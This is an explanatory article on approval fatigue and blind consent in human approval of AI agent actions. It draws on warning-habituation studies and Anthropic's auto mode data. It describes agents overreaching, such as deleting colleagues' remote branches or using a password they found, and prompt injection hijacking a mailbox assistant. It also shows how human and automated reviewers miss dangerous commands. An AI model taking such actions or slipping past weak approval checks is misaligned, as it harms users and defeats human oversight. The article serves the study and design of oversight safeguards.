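# Approval fatigue and blind consent in human-in-the-loop AI systems

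## What an approval prompt is meant to do

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Because agents sometimes take the wrong action, many developers require a person to approve certain actions first, an arrangement engineers call human-in-the-loop. Before each of these actions, the system pauses and shows an approval prompt, which is a message asking the person to allow or refuse that action. It goes ahead only if the person allows it. When an agent has misread its task, or an attacker has hijacked it, the prompt is often the last safeguard.

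Two failures weaken that safeguard. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more prompts. Blind consent is approval from someone who does not know what they are approving, because they did not read the prompt or could not have understood it. Browser makers and cryptocurrency wallet designers also ran into both problems.

### One request, from task to action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, and they can exist both on a developer's machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local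 copies.

When an agent proposes a command that would delete colleagues' branches from a remote server, a system with an approval prompt shows the user the command and waits for an answer before running it. If the user refuses, the agent is told and can try something else. If the user approves, the command runs with whatever access the user has given the agent, and the branches are deleted from the server. Preventing the deletion depends on the user noticing, from a line of shell syntax, that the command affects remote branches.

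Suppose a user asks an email agent to send a signed contract to a client. The agent searches a folder, picks a file, drafts a message and pauses for approval. The prompt shows a recipient, some text and the name of an attachment. Because a sent email is hard to take back, the user needs to check the address and the file before approving. But they may have to judge whether it's the right file from its name alone.

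*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of security risks maintained by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an assistant that should only summarise a user's mailbox. A malicious incoming email tricks it into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding that information to the attacker. One of the remedies is to require the user to review every drafted message and press send.

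### The dangers it is there to stop

The general purpose of approval prompts predates AI agents. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, design guidance from the project behind Google Chrome, describes a browser's permission prompt as a way to ensure that a website's access matches what the user intends and expects. Software needs to ask because it cannot reliably infer that intention. Agents make this problem worse because an agent with a command line can propose almost any action, whereas a website requests one named capability, such as the camera.

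Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior: the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. It uses a password it happened to find, or deletes something that was in its way.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far the effects will spread. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own.
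- Prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and these turn the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for it.

An approval prompt lets a person block a harmful action without diagnosing whether it comes from overreach, an honest mistake, prompt injection or a model with aims of its own. But the person needs different knowledge to recognize each one. Users ought to be best at catching overreach, because they know better than anyone what they asked for. An honest mistake is harder to catch because the user may share it. If the agent believes a database is a test copy, the user may believe that too. With prompt injection, the only sign may be an unfamiliar address. If the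 model has aims of its own, the user can put very little trust in any explanation it attaches to the request. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from its automated reviewer because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, but human approvers often see such prose along with the action.

### Four conditions for an approval that protects

An approval can protect someone only if all of these hold:

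1. The prompt shows the real action.
2. The person reads it.
3. The person can judge it.
4. The system executes what the person approved, and nothing else.

Printing a command doesn't always show the real action. An agent can write a dangerous program to a file and then ask to run the file with a command that looks harmless. Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to evaluate the file's contents in such cases, and to treat a chain of joined commands as one action. A human approver needs the same information, and a one-line prompt may not supply it.

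Chromium points out that prompts can include only limited detail because they interrupt people who are probably in the middle of something else.

A user can read a prompt carefully and still be unable to judge the request. Chromium's research found that browser users often decide sensibly about notifications, location, camera and microphone. They know what they would get in return, and they can picture the abuse. Access to the fonts on a computer is harder to judge. A site could recognise the device by its particular collection of fonts, but nothing about fonts would lead an ordinary user to think of that risk. Many agent requests are hard to judge for the same reason. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the computing cluster job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. A prompt showing that job's identifier would have helped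 only a user who recognised it.

The action that runs should be the one that was approved. In Claude Code, some extensions can change an action's input after a server has reviewed it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program can then deny the action because the server's verdict no longer applies to what would run. The same reasoning applies when the reviewer is a person.

Approval prompts can let many dangerous actions through even when each step of the approval usually works. Suppose a prompt describes a dangerous action truthfully nine times in ten, the person reads nine in ten of those prompts, and they correctly judge nine in ten of the prompts they read. They then stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the dangerous actions. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out people who refuse a dangerous action without reading the prompt. It also leaves out cases where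 the person correctly approves a harmless action but a different one runs.

### The permission modes on offer

Few products require approval for every action. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both let users choose how much the agent can do without approval, and their settings fall into roughly the same five categories.

| Arrangement | What decides | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
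| Ask every time | The user | Manual mode: a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network access | `untrusted`: a prompt before commands outside a trusted set |
| Standing rules | A permission set in advance | Rules that allow, refuse or ask about a class of actions | A network policy that allows, blocks or asks about destinations |
| Sandbox | The limits of an isolated environment | A sandbox for shell commands | `on-request`: work inside the sandbox, with a prompt to go beyond it |
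| Automated review | A model | Auto mode | `auto_review` |
| No checks | Nothing, with small exceptions | `bypassPermissions` | Full access, with approvals set to `never` |

Even the strictest setting does not ask every time. Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files in its working folder and run read-only commands without asking. At the other extreme, bypass mode still prompts before a few catastrophic deletions, though users can turn those prompts off too.

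Systems can also combine these arrangements. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody reads the prompts, while an approval policy without a sandbox relies entirely on the person's answer. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the system applies rules that refuse an action before it considers the permission mode, and those rules hold even in bypass mode. It applies rules that allow an action later, and seeks a new decision only about actions that are still unsettled. Several mechanisms may therefore have settled the easy cases before a person sees a prompt.

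Claude Code's default has also changed. When Anthropic wrote its engineering post, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user chose otherwise. According to its current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 onwards. In this mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions, and Claude Code turns back to the user if that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In Codex, the user is still the default reviewer, but OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a set-up for its own staff with automated review switched on, a mandatory sandbox and required approval for unfamiliar network domains.

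### Measuring whether the check works

A reviewer, human or machine, can fail in two directions, so it takes at least two numbers to describe one. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. The unsafe approval rate is the remainder:

unsafe approval rate = dangerous requests approved ÷ all dangerous requests = 1 − catch rate

The wrongful refusal rate covers the other direction:

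wrongful refusal rate = safe requests refused ÷ all safe requests

Anthropic uses the standard statistical names, false-negative rate for unsafe approvals and false-positive rate for wrongful refusals.

A reviewer can easily get a perfect catch rate, or a perfect record of not refusing safe requests, by doing badly on the other measure. Refusing everything gives a catch rate of 100% but lets no work get done, while approving everything avoids refusing safe requests but stops no dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure because of the base rate, the share of requests that are dangerous. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

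Anthropic's figures for its automated reviewer illustrate this trade-off. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of real overreach cases. Adding a slower second check cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. At those rates, for the same hypothetical 1,000 requests, the filter alone would block about 84 safe actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one on average, while the full system would block about 4 and miss one or two. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed action is compared with an interruption. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 real cases.

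The statistic people most often quote about human approvers is that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure how often users catch or approve unsafe requests. Perfect reviewers would accept 93% of requests if the other 7% were dangerous, but so would people who refused one request in fourteen at random.

### Who relies on human approval

Quite a lot of official and semi-official advice recommends human approval as a safeguard. OWASP recommends that a human approve high-impact actions before an application takes them. For example, a tool that writes social media posts should need the user's approval to publish them. OWASP traces the underlying weakness to agents having functions they don't need, permissions they don't need, or too much freedom to act alone. Approval addresses the last of these. In its example of a hijacked mailbox, OWASP suggests requiring the user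 to press send, but also giving the assistant a tool or a login that can only read mail. Unlike the send button, these two restrictions work even if the user isn't paying attention.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. Excessive agency, its name for this weakness, rose from sixth place to third. Citadelo, a security firm, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the recommended remedies stayed much the same and still include human approval of high-impact actions. It also reports that the new edition treats prompt injection as impossible to prevent reliably and advises designers to assume that an attack will eventually succeed. This makes every control behind the model, including the approval prompt, more important.

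Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells app makers to require human approval for all high-impact operations, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls for explicit approval before an agent sends external emails or deletes data. Anthropic, which develops agents, warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. OWASP lists human approval as a defence, but its separate list for agentic applications, as summarised in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, includes attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent to obtain unsafe approvals.

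Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *F1 — Over-Reliance & Automation Bias*, a catalogue of controls for AI risks, treats the technical design of the oversight mechanism as part of compliance, which would make the design of an approval prompt subject to the Act. But Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and overseers who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it.

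The article applies only to "high-risk" AI, which covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, along with AI in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is covered, while one that tidies a code repository generally is not. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for the listed uses, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

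## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

An approval prompt offers no protection if the person doesn't read it. People stop reading for at least four reasons. They may be habituated: their attention to the prompt has weakened because it keeps appearing without consequence. Danger may be so rare that they no longer expect it. Reading may take more time than it saves. Or they may trust the system that issues the prompt. These causes need different remedies. For example, changing a prompt's appearance can slow habituation, but it won't help with someone who has correctly concluded that reading isn't worth the time.

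Most of the evidence comes from browser warnings, phone permissions and consent dialogs, which researchers studied long before coding agents. Scrutiny also declines among users of coding agents.

### Habituation

People respond less to things they have seen before. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain this with a theory from 1970. The first time someone sees a warning, they form a mental model of it, and the brain automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention and relies on the model instead. If something looks new, the person pays attention again.

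Much of the direct evidence comes from researchers based mainly at Brigham Young University, who scanned people's brains while showing them the same warnings repeatedly. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) reported that activity in the brain's visual centres fell sharply as warnings repeated. It concluded that people tune out warnings because of how brains work, rather than because they are lazy or careless. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a large drop by the second viewing and further decreases after that.

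*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the decline continues over more viewings, and whether warnings differ from other things on a screen. The researchers showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software six times each, mixed with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. In 13 brain regions, the response kept falling over the six viewings. In two others it rose, which the researchers took as a sign of mind wandering. Tiredness doesn't explain the decline, because the screenshots shown only once still produced a stronger response than the last showing of the repeated images.

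Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screenshots in three brain regions, including one that other researchers connect with anticipating bad events. But in most regions, the response to warnings faded at about the same rate as the response to screenshots. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 study, in which people habituated more severely to warnings than to ordinary software, but both results show that people habituate even to alarming messages.

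Vance and colleagues followed the effect over a five-day working week by scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements. Each day they showed 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each, and 20 "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance changed, for example with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The average number of points on which people's eyes settled fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered between days, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. The researchers estimated that attention to the polymorphic warnings fell about a third more slowly within a session, and about a fifth more slowly across days, than attention to the unchanging ones.

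Someone who only glances at a warning may still recognise it and refuse, so the group also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who had to install and rank three apps every weekday. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They quizzed the students on these rules and warned that they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

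At the start, students refused 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end of three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. In a survey afterwards, they still rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

Rarity can't explain the decline, because about 37% of the warnings listed a dangerous permission. "Crying wolf" might explain some of it, since none of the students suffered any harm from installing a dangerous app and they may have learned to disbelieve the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that the students with changing warnings weren't harmed either, yet they kept refusing most of the dangerous apps. That's a good argument that habituation caused much of the decline. But refusals fell by 11 points in that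 group too, and the experiment can't show how much of this was habituation and how much was disbelief. The students were also doing an assigned task with permissions the researchers had made up, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

People habituated to a prompt can also miss a change in what it says. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which people saw a dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. This is worrying for agents because their approval prompts tend to keep the same frame and change only the command inside it.

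People may even be habituated to a prompt they have never seen. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and button labels that made the choice look voluntary reduced consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite requests would increase it. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that constant exposure to licence agreements had taught people to click through anything similar. That seems plausible, but they inferred it from how people answered and did not measure what those people had seen before.

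Layout affects consent too. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) varied a cookie notice's position, and the choices it offered and emphasised, in a four-month field study of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Visitors interacted more with a notice at the lower left, and emphasising or preselecting an option strongly affected what they chose. People who were considering the notice's content ought to be less sensitive to its position.

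### When danger is rare

People are more likely to miss things they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were that rare. The images varied, so the volunteers weren't tuning out one familiar picture.

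Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many such misses are slips. Just after pressing the key for "nothing there", their volunteers often realised they had seen the target, and they could catch the mistake if allowed to correct their last answer. This is less reassuring for approval prompts than for baggage screening, because an agent may carry out a command the moment the person approves it. In further experiments that year, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, but didn't make them any worse at telling targets from clutter.

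Up to a point, they were right to. Let p be the base rate of dangerous requests. Before the reviewer looks at a request, the odds that it is dangerous are p ÷ (1 − p). The evidence in the prompt then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that evidence would be if the request were dangerous than if it were safe. An ideal reviewer refuses when the resulting odds, multiplied by the cost of a wrong approval, are at least as large as the cost of a wrong refusal. Rearranged, this gives a threshold:

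refuse only if likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, refusing a safe request wastes 60 seconds, and approving a dangerous one leads to 40 hours (144,000 seconds) of repairs. The ideal reviewer then refuses only if what the prompt shows is more than 9,999 × (60 ÷ 144,000), or about 4.2, times as common in dangerous requests as in safe ones. If the prompt contains an unfamiliar web address, and such addresses are only three times as common in dangerous requests, the ideal reviewer still approves it.

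If the loss is 100 times larger, at 4,000 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.04. The reviewer should then refuse unless the evidence is more than 24 times as likely if the request is safe as it is if the request is dangerous. A reviewer who knows only these averages about a request should therefore approve it in the 40-hour case and refuse it in the 4,000-hour case, even though danger is equally rare in both.

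People don't know these numbers and have to guess them from experience, which is a poor guide. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, about nine in ten people who have answered 1,000 prompts will never have received a dangerous one. They can fairly conclude that dangerous requests are rare, but they have learned nothing about how much harm one would do, and the threshold depends just as much on that.

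Improving a prompt's appearance does not change the share of requests that are unsafe. To raise that share among the requests a person sees, a system has to approve more of the safe ones without asking.

### The cost of reading

The threshold applies to someone who has already looked at the evidence, but people first decide whether to look at all. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often deciding sensibly. Following the advice prevents some losses but takes time, and the experts who give the advice tend not to count that time. Herley calculated that if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a fake website tricks them into giving up a password, the time would be worth about a hundred times all the money lost to phishing. He also argued that practically every warning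 about a website's security certificate was a false alarm.

The same reasoning works for a single approval prompt. Suppose that a person who doesn't read will approve. Reading then pays only if

p × d × L > c

where p is again the base rate, d is the chance that reading reveals the danger, L is the loss from approving a dangerous request and c is the time it takes to read. With the same illustrative p of 1 in 10,000 and L of 40 hours, p × L comes to 14.4 seconds. If reading reveals the danger half the time, it's worth spending up to 7.2 seconds on each prompt. If it reveals the danger one time in ten, it's worth only 1.4 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read some 29 words in 7.2 seconds and about six words in 1.4. That might be enough for a short command, but not for the script that the command runs.

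If the loss is 4,000 hours, the same calculation justifies 12 minutes of reading at d = 0.5 and nearly two and a half minutes at d = 0.1. Careful reading is therefore easily worth the time for prompts that could lead to a very large loss, even if danger is rare.

The value of d depends heavily on the prompt. If the prompt omits the dangerous part, or the person can't recognise it, reading is mostly wasted effort, and people who have noticed this will stop reading. Making the prompt clearer raises d and making it shorter lowers c, while telling people to be more vigilant changes neither. Clarity and brevity can conflict, since the details that would reveal a danger also take time to read.

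Treating blind approval as rational has two problems. First, people usually can't tell which prompt carries the 4,000-hour loss until they have read at least part of it, so if they skip every prompt, they skip that one too. Second, the person who saves the time may not be the one who bears the loss. A developer who approves the deletion of colleagues' branches without reading the prompt saves a few seconds, but the colleagues may lose days of work. L is smaller for the developer than the true loss, so not reading can make sense for the developer even when it leaves the team worse off.

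### Trust in the system that asks

Even a person with time to read may not check a request if they trust the system that made it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two forms of this problem. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag, or to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

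Complacency appears mainly when people have other work to attend to. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers handled simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four in five when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the engines did well. Someone supervising an agent is usually dividing their attention too, because they delegated the task to get on with something else.

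A more recent review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), examined 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that overreliance depends on several things besides trust and attention, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify an answer. Explanations don't reliably help. If they are too technical or too simple, they can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. When an agent attaches a short justification to each request, the justification may therefore reassure people without helping them check anything.

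It is reasonable to trust an agent that has done good work all morning, since its next command is probably fine. But that record mostly reflects how well the agent handles ordinary tasks, and it is much weaker evidence of what will happen when the agent opens a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Making the agent more reliable on ordinary work could therefore make people less likely to catch the rare case in which someone has hijacked it. To avoid misplaced trust, people need an independent way to check the request, such as seeing the actual recipient of an email or a list of the files a command will delete, taken from the system itself instead of from the agent's description.

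### Warnings that most people heed

People don't ignore every warning, though security researchers used to say more or less that they did. Akhawe and Felt (2013) disproved this in *Alice in Warningland*. They analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing, and counted how often people clicked through to the website anyway.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
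|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's identity not verified (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies found that people heeded warnings much less often, but Akhawe and Felt point out that most of those studies tested older designs, and that people take more risks in a laboratory. In a 2007 study, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

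Malware and phishing warnings are almost never false alarms, so p is close to 1 and, under both formulas, it makes sense to take them seriously. An SSL warning, by contrast, appears when the browser can't verify a website's identity, which may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection or only that someone has misconfigured the server. People who click through more SSL warnings may simply be responding to the lower probability of an attack.

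Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate partly reflects how the browser counted and repeated its warnings. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a faulty site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt explain that a person who turned back from one faulty site but visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The extra warnings may also have worn Chrome users down. Chrome users couldn't bypass the warning on certain important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers.

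Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. But Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did. So it would be unwise to assume that developers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people because they understand them better.

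Phone permissions got far less attention than browser warnings. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions* (2012). At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and about the same share of survey respondents said they did. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a presentation of the results that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed. Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

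Akhawe and Felt recorded what people did after a warning, while Felt and colleagues asked whether people had looked at a prompt and understood it. The prompts also differed in several ways, so comparing the studies can't show which feature mattered most. But the differences between the prompts fit the four causes. A malware warning fills the page, appears only when something is very probably wrong, and lets people leave with one click. Android's permission list appeared before every installation, usually for a harmless app, and refusing it meant giving up something the user had just chosen. Agents' approval prompts are mostly like the permission list. They appear often, nearly all of them are for harmless actions, and refusing one delays work the person wants done.

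## How many dangerous requests people catch

It's easy to count how often people approve an agent's requests, but much harder to measure how often they catch a dangerous one, because in ordinary use nobody records which requests were dangerous. The most direct evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The experiment has weaknesses and nobody appears to have repeated it, but damage reports and developer surveys also suggest that people often approve requests without looking closely.

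### What approval rates can show

The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code users dates from March 2026. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex.

Neither a 93% nor a 97% approval rate shows how many dangerous requests people catch. Suppose people answer 10,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. If they approve 97%, they refuse 300, which could include all of the dangerous requests or none of them. As long as no more than 3% of requests are dangerous, a 97% approval rate is compatible with any catch rate from 0% to 100%. Above 3%, the approval rate limits how many they can catch. If 6% of requests were dangerous, for example, people who refused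 3% could catch at most half of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic doesn't explain the rise from 93% to 97%. Users may have become more careless, but Claude Code may instead have proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the mix of people who still answer prompts may have changed once auto mode became available.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything they see. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they think it is dangerous. They are also likely to be thinking about the task when they review a plan, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts them in the middle of something else. Nobody knows what share of the plans deserved rejection, so 39% isn't a catch rate either.

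The 97% also covers only actions that still trigger a permission prompt in Claude Code. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically. About 62% had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In those sessions, users usually get no chance to refuse a dangerous action. Users must therefore stop a smaller share of all dangerous actions than of those that trigger a prompt.

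### An experiment with planted commands

To measure a catch rate, Anthropic needed requests it already knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did not run anything dangerous.

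The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and approved the other 86.4%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported the number of commands that only the person or only the model stopped, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
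| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People added very little to the automated review. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, so a system that required approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, people would have caught about 16. The commands the model missed may have been harder for people too, though six cases are too few to be sure. These testers were also approving actions throughout a session, and someone who saw only a few prompts a day might have done better.

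Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers, who were a different group, refused routine commands about as often, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than a harmless one.

The prompts displayed the dangerous command, so the testers who approved it must have not read it, misjudged it or not cared, but the experiment can't show which. If nine in ten people who read the command would have refused it, a catch rate of 13.6% means about 15% of testers read it, or about 27% if only half would have refused.

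It also can't show how carefulness varies between people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The result could mean that about one person in seven is reliably careful, or that everyone is careful about one time in seven. A company choosing who should approve sensitive actions would want to know which. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and a low average among testers doesn't contradict that.

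### Would real users do better?

The most serious objection to the 13.6% figure is that the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had almost nothing to lose from a wrong approval. By the reasoning in the previous section, reading the prompt wasn't worth even a second of their time. Some may have noticed the command and assumed it would do no harm in a test environment. Real users should catch more, though nobody knows how much more.

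Research on browser warnings gives a very rough idea of how much real stakes might raise the catch rate. In the 2007 study of a bank's website, participants using their own passwords were about a third more likely than participants overall to heed the warning. The same proportional increase would raise the testers' catch rate to about 18%. Real stakes would have to make people more than six times as likely to refuse to match auto mode's 89%.

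In other ways the test was easier than real life. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake, such as deleting the wrong branches, can look like ordinary work. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

But planted commands probably gave people little chance to use their main advantage over a model, which is knowing what they meant. Anthropic examined real cases of overreach that auto mode missed and found that in most of them, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history, and would know this immediately if they read the prompt. So the gap between people and model may be smaller for overreach than for planted commands.

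Even after three weeks of unchanging warnings, the students in the app experiment refused more than half of the dangerous apps. They had a list of permissions to refuse and saw them often, while Anthropic's testers had no such list and encountered a single planted command. Some of the difference in how many they caught is probably because the students knew what to look for and expected to find it, unlike someone using an agent to get work done.

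### What Anthropic left out

The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the planted prompt. If it didn't, the later prompts may have come up during different tasks or shown different commands. Even with randomisation, only testers who answered more than 50 prompts could see a planted command that late, and that group may include more people who click quickly. No tester saw one dangerous command early and another late, so the experiment didn't measure a decline within one person. The result fits the research on habituation, but the true effect could be smaller or larger than 12 percentage points.

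Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its plans, although the vendor, not Anthropic, recorded the testers' answers. Anthropic didn't publish the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. They also can't tell whether the vendor used hundreds of different commands or repeated a few. If it repeated a few, auto mode's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent tests.

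It isn't clear whether the testers were developers. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A tester who doesn't write software might not recognise that a shell command is destructive.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode wrongly refused harmless commands in the experiment, so readers can't tell how many auto mode would have blocked to reach its 89%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which is reassuring, but that figure comes from the company's own staff at work.

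Willison, a software developer commenting on the announcement, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stopped every prompt injection in an outside evaluation.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with coding agents. The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which non-developers supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which were overreach. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of production sessions, but that comparison comes from the same company as the experiment.

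Independent tests of automated reviewers suggest that 89% is too optimistic for less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but details such as the action's scope were not. Auto mode's miss rate was well above the 17% Anthropic had reported for real overreach, particularly because it didn't check file edits. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems for approving or restricting an agent's commands, on tasks that hid the harmful behaviour inside the tools a command invoked. Even the best system had a harmful-outcome rate of 35.3%.

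Neither paper gives a reason to think better of the human result, because people reading the same commands would face the same ambiguity and hidden behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that people answering routine prompts, with little at stake, will approve most of the obviously dangerous commands among them. It's weaker evidence of the exact share that developers would catch when working on their own code.

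### Reports of real damage

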